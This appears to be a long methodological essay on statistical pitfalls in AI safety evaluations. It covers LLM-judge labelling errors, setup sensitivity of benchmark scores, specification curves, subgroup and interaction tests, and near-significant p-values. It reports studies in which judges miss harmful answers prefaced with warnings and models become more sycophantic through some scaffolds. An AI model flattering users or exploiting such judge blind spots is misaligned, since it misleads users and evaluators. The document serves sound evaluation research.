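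Baumann and colleagues then wrote 2,361 hypotheses that a social scientist might test, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran a logistic regression, a standard test for differences in yes-or-no data, first on the trusted labels and then on the labels from every combination of model and prompt, for a total of 1.4 million regressions. A combination led to a wrong conclusion if its labels gave a significant difference where the trusted labels gave none, no significant difference where the trusted labels gave one, or a significant difference in the opposite direction.

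| Labels from | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall risk weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally. On this measure, the smallest models did barely better than random labels. GPT-4o did best, but its false positive rate was five times the 5% that the test is supposed to guarantee. When GPT-4o correctly found an effect, its estimate of the effect's size was off by 40% on average.

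A researcher who wanted a particular answer could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 98% of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68%, at least one reversed it. These figures are high partly because a single combination is enough to count. With 90 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 99%. When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, which left 35 to 49 combinations per task, they could still produce a false positive for 70% of hypotheses and hide a real effect for 68%. The 31% is more useful to an honest evaluator because it is an average over all the prompts and doesn't assume that anyone searched for a particular result.

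Some of these errors are minor. A result that moves from p = 0.055 to p = 0.045 counts as a false positive although the evidence has hardly changed, and the error rate was close to 70% for hypotheses near the significance threshold. The trusted labels are also only a sample, so a difference they miss may still exist. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge both points and report that their estimates hold up when they allow for uncertainty in the trusted labels. Error rates also stayed high well away from the threshold, so borderline cases don't account for all the errors.

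Accurate labelling did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt scored 0.93 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect labelling, and still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a low risk either. The researchers coded two features of the prompts, whether they included examples and how detailed they were, and these explained almost none of the variation in errors. Wording can still matter, because the same researchers found that small rephrasings could change a model's accuracy a good deal.

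The 21 remedies tested differed in how to pick texts for people to label, how to combine those labels with the model's, and which model to use. Discarding the model's labels and using 100 human ones reduced the false positive rate to about 10%. Adding human labels to the model's without correction left the rate at 30% or more.

Statistical corrections use the human-labelled texts to estimate the model's errors and adjust the regression. One of them, Confidence-Driven Inference, lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, correction raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, which was still about 20%. Picking whichever model did best on a human-labelled sample helped by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

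The right remedy for a safety evaluator depends on the claim. An evaluator who claims that an intervention works should worry most about false positives and would want the correction. When checking that the intervention has done no damage, the evaluator should worry about missed effects, and a correction that causes many more of them to be missed could be worse than no correction.

### How far this carries over to judges in safety tests

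The 31% error rate can't be assumed to apply to safety evaluations, because Baumann and colleagues tested no safety judges and their strongest model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The risk of error fell as models improved, though with diminishing returns. It also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for political ideology with some models. Deciding whether an answer contains working instructions for a weapon may be one of the easier tasks, and deciding whether it is sycophantic or deceptive is probably harder. The researchers also made scoring easier for the models by removing texts on which human annotators disagreed, while a safety evaluator usually has to score ambiguous answers too.

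The same mechanism applies to AI safety evaluations, where an LLM judge labels texts and the evaluator compares the share labeled "unsafe" in two groups. The social scientists made the same kind of comparison with manifestos. In safety tests, both groups contain answers to the same prompts, so some of the judge's mistakes will cancel out unless the intervention changes the style of the answers and style affects the judge's labels.

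Suppose both versions of a model truly fail on 10% of prompts. The judge labels every answer from the original model correctly but misses 30% of the changed model's failures, because the changed model opens its harmful answers with a warning. The measured failure rates are 10% and 7%. With 500 prompts per version, the judge has mislabelled 15 of 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 98.5% that would satisfy most reviewers. Collecting more data makes the false three-point improvement more statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001 at 2,000 prompts per version.

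Arawjo provides more direct evidence, finding that tests run on LLM judges' scores give too many false positives. The lesson from the annotation study is to have people label a random sample of answers from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and to compare the judge's error rates between versions. A single overall accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem in the example.

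In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) worry that researchers may adjust a prompt until the model gives the output they want. They call this prompt-hacking, and also coin the term "PARKing", for Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes. Their paper is an opinion piece with no data, but the practice is easy to fall into innocently. An evaluator may revise the judge's instructions until the labels look right, and labels look right more readily when they match what the evaluator expected. Rerunning the published prompt won't expose this, because it reproduces the result without revealing the earlier prompts.

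Kosch and Feger recommend that researchers preregister their prompts and record every later change. They also advise against using language models for most data analysis. That advice is hard to follow in safety evaluation, where one test can produce thousands of long answers, and human scoring also involves choices that can change the results. Baumann and colleagues note that a researcher could manipulate results by choosing annotators or rewriting their guidelines, although the cost makes this impractical on a large scale.

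### How much the set-up moves benchmark scores

The best figures on how much set-up affects scores come from tests of a model's capability rather than its safety. *Why benchmarking is hard* is a newsletter post giving the personal views of staff at Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently. It reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%.

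Prompts and temperature mattered less. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and four popular software packages run it with different prompts and temperatures between 0 and 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, a single run has a standard error of three points, so a six-point spread is unremarkable. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* cites the same range as evidence that configuration changes results but omits that the differences were not significant.

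The company hosting the model made the largest difference. The Decoder describes a chart in which GLM-4.6, another open model, scores around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Much of this gap came from faults such as empty replies, truncated answers and rejected requests. Epoch AI counted errors that remained after up to three retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't do for the scores it normally publishes. A rule that excluded these errors would have shrunk the gap.

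In a safety test, the same faults could have the opposite effect, making a model on an unreliable provider look safer than it is. A judge may well mark an empty reply as safe because it contains nothing harmful.

Developers also change their own methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, and that OpenAI took a majority vote over 64 attempts for o1 but only 8 for o3 on AIME, a mathematics test. Still, Epoch AI found that the GPQA-Diamond scores developers publish match those from independent runs, so set-up doesn't always distort the result.

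A swing of 11 or 15 points is much larger than the few points of improvement that many interventions produce. An evaluator who runs both versions of a model under the same set-up avoids most of this problem, since the set-up affects both scores. The risk is greatest when someone compares failure rates from two developers' reports, or when a paper takes its "before" figure from an older publication.

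### Running every defensible analysis

Baumann and colleagues suggest that researchers could report results across all reasonable configurations instead of just one. Steegen et al. (2016) had already proposed this for data processing in psychology and called it a multiverse analysis. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a similar procedure that ends with a significance test. In a safety evaluation, a specification would be one complete set of choices, such as one template, one judge, one exclusion rule and one statistical model.

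1. List every choice between the question and the final number, and the defensible options for each.
2. Form all the combinations, and remove any that are invalid or that nearly duplicate another. If too many remain, draw a few thousand at random.
3. Estimate the intervention's effect under each combination.
4. Sort the estimates from smallest to largest and plot them. Under each point, mark the choices that produced it, so that readers can see which choices move the result.
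5. Report the median estimate, the share of estimates with the same sign, and the share that also reach significance.
6. Shuffle the data so that no real effect remains, repeat the whole analysis several hundred times, and count how often the shuffled results look as strong as the real ones.

Step 6 is necessary because the specifications share data. Simonsohn and colleagues show this with a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Feminine names were deadlier in 1,704 of the 1,728 reasonable specifications they found, but only 37 specifications gave significant results. When the researchers shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, 425 of the shuffled data sets gave at least 37 significant results, for a joint p-value of 0.85. Even the agreement in sign was unremarkable, with a p-value of 0.156, because a chance pattern in the data pushes the estimates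 from all the specifications the same way.

The method can also support a finding. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which employers received fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. Applicants with those names got fewer callbacks in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. Fewer than 1 in 500 shuffled data sets produced results as strong.

For a safety intervention, the evaluator would randomly swap the labels "original" and "changed" for each prompt, using the same swap in every specification. This uses the saved scores, so the model doesn't need to generate new answers. Most of the computation happens earlier, in step 3, when the model has to answer under every template and temperature.

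The method's weakness is that someone must decide which analyses are defensible. Simonsohn and colleagues say that only an expert can do this, and that different experts will draw up different lists. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) show how a careless list can hide a real effect. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 combinations is fully justified. The other 31, or 97% of the curve, are worse analyses that may hide the effect. They cite a study of teenagers' well-being that included more than 15,000 measures made from parts of questionnaires. A single item from one of these questionnaires had an estimated reliability of 0.14, against about 0.80 for the full version.

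They recommend sorting choices before running anything. Options that should give equivalent results belong in the curve together. If one option is better on principle, the researcher should use only that one. If nobody knows whether the options are equivalent or one is better, the researcher can run them all but should call the analysis exploratory. Two paraphrases of the same template are probably equivalent, but a keyword classifier and a judge validated against human labels are not equivalent ways to detect refusals, so an evaluator shouldn't average over them.

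In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a post on Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) warns against reading the share of agreeing results as evidence of which answer is correct. She sees no reason to expect researchers who can't agree on one analysis to agree on a whole set. LLM judges add another problem. If every judge on the list overlooks harmful answers that open with a warning, every specification will show an improvement. Shuffling won't reveal this, because the judges' scores really do differ between the two versions.

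Jessica also points out that an AI agent can already find the decision points in a published paper and generate the multiverse with little effort. When the data are available, this removes most of the labour from steps 2 to 6, but step 1 still requires as much judgement as before.

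## How effects differ between models, languages and tasks

A safety intervention can work well on average but still do harm in some cases. For example, a filter might block more harmful answers in English but let more through in Swahili. Evaluators look for such cases by separately analysing subgroups of their results, such as those for one model, one language or one type of task. This can reveal real harm that they might miss if they reported only the average, but if they examine every subgroup, they will probably also find differences that are due only to chance.

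An average can hide harm. Suppose a filter is tested on 900 English prompts and 100 Swahili ones, with a 10% failure rate in both languages beforehand. The filter cuts English failures from 90 to 54 but doubles Swahili failures from 10 to 20. The overall failure rate falls from 10% to 7.4%, with a p-value of about 0.04, so the evaluator can truthfully report a significant improvement. The result also depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers in each language, the same filter would have raised the overall failure rate from 10% to 13%.

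### Six models with the same true effect

Splitting the results can mislead just as badly. For example, an intervention might lower the failure rate from 12% to 8% on each of six models. If the evaluator gives each model 146 prompts with the intervention and 146 without it, or 876 per condition in total, the whole study has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result when the effect is real.

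A study with 80% power has a true effect about 2.80 times its standard error. Each of the six models supplies a sixth of the data, so its standard error is √6 times larger, and the effect on one model is 2.80/√6, or 1.14, standard errors. A significant result requires an estimate of at least 1.96 standard errors. Each model has about a 21% chance of reaching that threshold, so on average about one of the six will show a significant improvement.

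Any given model also has a 12.6% chance of appearing to get worse, which happens when its result falls more than 1.14 standard errors below the true effect. The chance that at least one of the six appears to get worse is 1 − 0.874^6, or about 56%. Although the true effect is four points for all six, the best will typically show an improvement of 8.4 points and the worst a slight deterioration.

About three times in four, such a study will find a significant improvement in at least one model and no significant improvement in at least one other. The evaluator could then wrongly report that the intervention "works for some models but not others". The measured effects for the models that seem to benefit will also be exaggerated, because a single model needs a measured drop of about 6.9 points to reach significance.

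### Testing the difference itself

Comparing two p-values is a mistake when the claim is about how two effects differ. For example, an intervention might cut failures from 60 to 40 out of 500 on model A (p ≈ 0.035) and from 60 to 55 out of 500 on model B (p ≈ 0.62). These results don't establish that the intervention works on A and not on B, because neither p-value tests the difference between the two effects.

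An interaction test does. It takes the difference between the two effects and divides it by that difference's standard error:

z = (d_A − d_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Here the effects are four points and one point, with standard errors of about 1.9 and 2.0. The difference is three points with a standard error of 2.8, so z is about 1.1 and the p-value is 0.28. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points. The intervention might therefore work much better on A, equally well on both, or slightly better on B. (This treats all the answers as independent. If both models answer the same prompts, the analysis should allow for that.)

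With more than two subgroups, the test checks whether the effects vary more than expected from their standard errors. Applied to the six identical models, it would find a difference in only 5% of studies, whereas counting significant results would suggest a difference in about 75%.

Interaction tests need a lot of data. Let s be the standard error of the effect in a whole study. If the evaluator splits the study into two equal halves, the effect in each half has a standard error of √2 × s, and the difference between them has a standard error of √(2s² + 2s²), or 2s. Halving a standard error takes four times the sample. So if an intervention improves safety by six points on one half and two on the other, the four-point difference takes four times as much data to detect as the four-point average. A study with 80% power for the average has about 29% power for that difference. Detecting a two-point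 difference would take sixteen times as much data as detecting the four-point average.

The difference is easier to detect when the intervention works on only one half. If the effect is eight points on one half and zero on the other, the average is still four, but the difference is now eight, and the study has the same 80% power to detect it. Interaction tests therefore have fairly good power to detect complete failure in a large subgroup but poor power to detect modest differences, so a non-significant result is poor evidence that all subgroups respond alike.

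Whether two effects differ can also depend on whether the scale is proportional or absolute. If an intervention cuts the failure rate from 40% to 20% on one model and from 4% to 2% on another, it halves the rate on both, but the reductions are 20 and 2 percentage points. Effects in opposite directions differ on either scale.

### Six models and three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran these tests on a large set of real evaluations. Gringras put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick, using the versions available in February 2026. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first can then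 revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers them separately, and combines the answers.

The four benchmarks contained 2,617 questions:

- BBQ, a test of social bias (800 questions)
- TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods (817)
- a sycophancy test, in which users state an opinion and the safe answer is one that does not simply side with them (500)
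- a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones (500)

Six models in four set-ups gave 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. The version of the paper dated 1 October 2026 analyses the remaining 60,112.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% through ReAct, 75.0% through the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% through map-reduce. Before collecting data, Gringras registered a margin of ±2 percentage points, within which a change would count as too small to matter. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Both effects passed an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies inside such a margin, and both were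 statistically significant (p = 0.017 after Holm's correction). These results are compatible because a large study can show that an effect is small but probably not zero. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

The next table shows the effects by benchmark, in percentage points. The benchmark rows include only questions answered in both set-ups, so they can differ slightly from the raw differences.

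| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy (five models) | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All four, pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold had a negligible effect on average, but it lowered scores by 7.6 points on BBQ and raised them by 4.1 on TruthfulQA. Only four of the twelve benchmark-level effects passed the equivalence test. On BBQ, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer and the correct response is "can't tell", but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage does contain the answer.

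The critic may have made the models too ready to answer "unknown", which BBQ marks as wrong when the passage gives the answer. Gringras found some support for this in a follow-up experiment, where forceful instructions to review answers for bias raised the share of "unknown" answers to such questions from 9.4% to 31.6%. BBQ accuracy fell on all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) to 22 points (Mistral Large 2). But similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores on all six.

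### Opus 4.6 and Llama 4

Effects also varied between models, and the variation was widest under map-reduce.

| Model | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | excluded |
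| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models, pooled | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

Map-reduce affected sycophancy in opposite directions in different models. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 but rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average change was +0.4 points, so a developer who relied on it would be wrong by about 17 points for Opus 4.6 and 18 for Llama 4.

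These are the two most extreme of five models, so chance has probably exaggerated the gap between them, but it can't explain much of it. With about 500 questions per model in each set-up, the 35.6-point difference has a standard error of about four points. The registered interaction test across all models and benchmarks gave a chi-squared statistic of 493, when chance alone would give about 15. The corresponding test for differences between benchmarks gave 938, when chance alone would give about 9.

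The smaller effects in the table are less reliable. The study has 60,112 answers in total, but each combination of model, benchmark and set-up has only 500 to 817 questions. Gringras calculated that 500 questions give 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 points from a 90% baseline, so many drops of two or three points on a single benchmark would go undetected. Gemini's change of −2.3 points under ReAct also depends on how the evaluator treats answers that the scoring program can't read. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the effect is −1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and +0.6 if they are dropped.

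The models may have reacted differently because, when map-reduce split a question, the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions more often for some models than for others. This happened on 50.4% of questions for Opus 4.6 and 25.8% for Llama 4. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of cases where its sub-questions repeated these details and in 46.0% of cases where they did not. But the two groups contained different questions, and Gringras found the pattern after seeing the data. DeepSeek repeated the details most often, on 58.0% of questions, yet its score fell by only 4.2 points.

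Part of map-reduce's overall effect may come from the test rather than the model. Half of the 150 questions that Gringras traced through map-reduce contained multiple-choice options, but almost none of the sub-questions did. The model therefore answered open-ended questions and matched its answers to the options at the end. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA for four models, and none of it for Llama 4.

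Changing the question format can alter which model looks safest. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of five models on multiple-choice questions. It resisted the user in 57.1% of its answers, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6. On open-ended versions of the same 70 questions, Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic, resisting in 75.0% of its answers, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so some of the change may be due to scoring.

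### One safety score per model

If models react so differently to benchmarks and scaffolds, a single overall safety score may say little about a model. Gringras measured this with a generalizability coefficient, G, which estimates how well a model's average score would hold up on other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

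The error variance comes from models reacting differently to particular benchmarks and scaffolds, and it shrinks as the evaluator averages over more of them. A G of 1 would mean that models rank the same whichever benchmarks and scaffolds the evaluator picks. The estimate was 0.251. The variance between models was about 0.00069, so their true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The error has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and most of it comes from the choice of benchmarks.

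The 95% interval for G is wide, from 0.000 to 0.879, because the calculation uses only five models. The composite could therefore be anything from useless to very good. This supports the paper's advice not to base release decisions on a single score, but it doesn't show that composite scores are unreliable in general. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. Gringras projects that testing the models on twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the original estimate to only about 0.51.

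The paper also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of scaffold explains 0.5%. Much of the 15.1% is because some benchmarks are harder than others, since models gave safe direct answers to 90.8% of BBQ questions and 33.8% of sycophancy questions. The 0.5% is an average effect, which can hide changes in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's score differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst set-ups.

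### How the results hold up under other analyses

Gringras recomputed the pooled effects in a specification curve, which runs every defensible analysis. The main curve has 18 versions, which differ in the benchmarks and models included and in how they treat unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer relative to direct use in all 18, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73. A wider exploratory curve has 384 versions, 256 of which include map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the odds in 249 of those 256, significantly in 233.

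The multi-agent scaffold's results were less consistent. Its effect was significant in 15 of the 18 main versions, and the main analysis shows a small loss of safety. But in the exploratory curve, which uses only five models, 74.2% of versions show a significant improvement. Its pooled effect of −0.8 is therefore weak evidence of either harm or benefit. When Opus 4.6 was left out, the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were also no longer significant, while map-reduce's loss shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained highly significant.

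The registration called for curves with 1,000 to 2,000 versions and for 500 random shuffles of the data, but the paper's curves have only 18 and 384 versions, and it has no joint significance test. The missing test matters little for map-reduce, because the effect is so large, but without it, nobody can say how surprising the multi-agent results are.

The paper lists its other departures from the registered plan:

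- Gringras replaced the registered statistical model, a mixed model, with a logistic regression that allows for repeated use of the same questions.
- Mistral Large 2 joined the original five models before unblinding.
- The main analysis uses only the short-context versions of the prompts.
- A configuration error limited scaffolded answers to 1,024 tokens instead of the planned 2,048, which may have cut some answers short and made scaffolds look worse.

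The sycophancy benchmark was also added later, because the questions first registered under that name turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras registered the replacement in an addendum and kept the old questions as a control. Of the four registered predictions about particular benchmarks, only the prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy was confirmed.

Gringras's earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, gave some figures that the paper has since revised.

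| Result | Earlier post | Version of 1 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Direct answers that resisted sycophancy | 29.2% | 33.8% |
| Safe answers on BBQ, multiple choice (format experiment) | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| Variation explained by benchmark | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| Composite reliability, G | 0.000 (0.000 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0.000 to 0.879) |

The post had reported that all three scaffolds slightly reduced sycophancy on average, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. This finding changed when answers from the wrong Gemini model, one mislabelled model out of six, were removed. Without those answers, only the multi-agent scaffold has a significant effect. The results for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 stayed the same. The post also treated a reliability of zero as established, although its interval reached 0.752.

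### Aspirin and star signs

The standard warning about subgroups in medical research comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) gives the figures. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned none, a difference far too large to be due to chance. When the researchers divided the patients by astrological birth sign, aspirin seemed to halve mortality among Capricorns but seemed useless among patients born under Libra or Gemini, with 150 deaths on aspirin and 147 on placebo.

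An interaction test would not have ruled out an effect of star signs on how aspirin works, although nobody believes there is one. Comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten signs, where there were 654 deaths on aspirin and 869 on placebo, gives a p-value of roughly 0.02, assuming equal numbers of patients in each arm. This p-value is misleading because the researchers picked the two signs after seeing the results, and there are 66 ways to pick two signs from twelve. Using an interaction test avoids comparing the wrong p-values, but it doesn't correct for searching for the subgroup.

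More plausible subgroup results have affected real patients. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". Only 179 of the trial's 585 patients were women. The FDA approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

Researchers treated a similar result more cautiously in a later trial of healthy older people. In *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding*, aspirin appeared to halve the rate of ischaemic stroke among participants aged 85 and over. The 95% interval for the hazard ratio was 0.25 to 0.99, which is just significant when taken alone. The researchers discounted the result because it rested on 38 strokes and the interaction test gave p = 0.15. Even estimates in opposite directions may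 not establish a difference between subgroups. In the POPADAD trial of aspirin in people with diabetes, the hazard ratio was 0.81 for patients with lower blood pressure at the ankle and 1.28 for the rest, with an interaction p-value of 0.089.

Medicine's criteria for subgroup claims follow from such cases. Researchers should name the subgroup in advance and predict which way the effect will differ. They should test only a few subgroups, each for a stated reason, and run an interaction test. Other studies should show the same difference. *Exploratory trials, confirmatory observations* adds that readers should be sceptical of subgroup findings made after the fact, however significant.

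Reviewers have turned these criteria into checklists. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* describes one called ICEMAN, which reviewers use to check whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation. Another checklist has ten questions and no final score. In *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, reviewers using this second checklist ran the interaction test themselves whenever a trial had not reported one.

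Peto considers even these safeguards only partial. A single subgroup analysis named in advance deserves somewhat more trust than others, but when a protocol names several, their results can still be seriously wrong. Peto usually advises assuming that the proportional effect in the whole trial applies to each subgroup, and giving little weight to the subgroup's own result.

### Which criteria suit AI models

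That advice suits AI models less well than patients. A developer who releases Opus 4.6 needs to know how the intervention affects Opus 4.6, not its average effect across six models. Different companies also train their models on different data with different methods, so there is less reason to expect the models to respond alike, and Gringras's interaction tests show that they often don't. The average is a better guide for subgroups within one model, such as harmful requests about different topics. For cases between these two, an evaluator can use partial pooling, which moves each subgroup's estimate towards the average and moves noisier estimates further.

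Replication is far easier for AI models than for medical trials. An evaluator can write new questions and rerun two models in an afternoon, whereas doctors could not quickly repeat the 1978 trial with several thousand women. If the gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 really is about 36 points, putting roughly 50 new sycophancy questions to both models, directly and through map-reduce, would have an 80% chance of confirming it and require about 200 answers. A four-point gap would require about 3,800 questions, or more than 15,000 answers. Evaluators therefore have little excuse for publishing a large, surprising subgroup difference without repeating it, but small differences still take many more questions to confirm.

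Because reruns are easy, an evaluator who notices an odd result in one language can also write down the expected difference and test it on fresh prompts before publishing. The Opus–Llama result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it still needs this kind of test. Gringras registered the interaction test but did not predict which models would move in which direction or repeat the comparison on new questions.

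Rerunning an evaluation protects only against chance results, because a judge that favours one model's style will do so again on new questions. Gringras built the evaluation software mainly with Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested, and asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software developed using a different model. The Gemini error shows that evaluators must also check which model answered. By the time someone tries to repeat a result, the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, and testing its successor would not replicate the original study.

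Limiting the number of subgroups matters less for models than for languages or types of task. An evaluation usually covers a few models, and readers can see whether the evaluator has reported them all. But the evaluator can split the same answers by language, topic, prompt length, tone or any combination of these, and readers can't tell how many splits the evaluator tried.

An evaluator who claims that a scaffold harms Opus 4.6 more than Llama 4 needs an interaction test, which checks whether the scaffold's effect differs between the two models. To decide whether Opus 4.6 is safe to release with that scaffold, the developer needs only a precise estimate for Opus 4.6, based on enough prompts to detect the smallest harm that would change the decision.

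## Results that just miss significance and claims of no effect

Many comparisons in a safety evaluation give a p-value just above 0.05, which neither establishes an effect nor rules one out. Evaluators tend to overstate such a result, calling it a "trend towards significance" when it favours the intervention and "no significant harm" when it doesn't.

### What a p-value of 0.06 means

Suppose an intervention lowers the number of harmful answers from 60 to 42 out of 500. The p-value is 0.06, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from −0.1 to 7.3 percentage points. With 41 harmful answers instead of 42, the p-value would be 0.046 and the interval would run from 0.1 to 7.5 points. The evidence is almost the same, but by convention only the second result is significant. An evaluator who wrote "no effect" in the first case would be wrong, because the data fit a reduction of seven points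 about as well as they fit no reduction at all.

A p-value of 0.06 is still weak evidence of an effect. If an intervention does nothing, all p-values are equally likely, so a test is as likely to produce one between 0.05 and 0.10 as one below 0.05. Among twelve independent outcomes with no true effect, the chance of at least one p-value between 0.05 and 0.10 is 46%, the same as the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 threshold. An evaluator who counts near misses as support has in effect raised the threshold to 0.10, which raises the chance that at least one of the twelve qualifies to 72%.

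Repeating an evaluation that just missed significance will often not produce a significant result. A p-value of 0.06 means that the measured effect is 1.88 standard errors from zero, while significance requires 1.96. If the true effect equals the measured one, identical repeats will scatter around 1.88, and about 47% of them will reach significance. The share is probably lower if the evaluator picked the result from the better half of twelve outcomes, because such selection favors overestimated effects.

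P-values just below 0.05 are not much stronger evidence than p-values just above it. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* reports 100,000 simulated tests of a real effect, with power near 80%, of which 1,424 gave a p-value between 0.045 and 0.05. If there were no effect, about 500 in 100,000 tests would fall in that range. So if half the interventions that evaluators test work, about 26% of the results in that range are false positives. A similar calculation for p-values near 0.06 gives a false positive share of about a third.

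### Why "trend" misleads

Researchers in other fields use such phrases often. *Analysis of 567,758 randomized controlled trials published over 30 years* found phrases for "almost significant" results in 8.65% of medical trials. In psychology, researchers described almost 40% of p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as marginally significant, according to *The Prevalence of Marginally Significant Results in Psychology Over Time*.

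Dairy scientists also describe p-values just above 0.05 as a "trend" towards significance. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* objects that a trend is a pattern across several results, so a single p-value can't be one. It also objects that nobody describes a p-value of 0.04 as trending towards non-significance, though the same reasoning should apply as for 0.06.

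Calling the result a "trend" also implies that more data would have made it significant. That is true only if the effect is real, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. Suppose the evaluator in the example adds 500 prompts per version and pools all the data. If the true reduction is the 3.6 points she measured, the pooled result has an 84% chance of being significant. If the intervention does nothing, the chance is 19%, and the p-value will typically rise to about 0.18.

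Extra prompts are easy to add, so evaluators will be tempted to add them when a result just misses significance. The usual test assumes that the sample size was fixed in advance, and adding prompts only after a near miss creates false positives. *Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* points out that reviewers encourage this practice, because they ask for more participants when p is 0.07 but almost never when it is 0.03.

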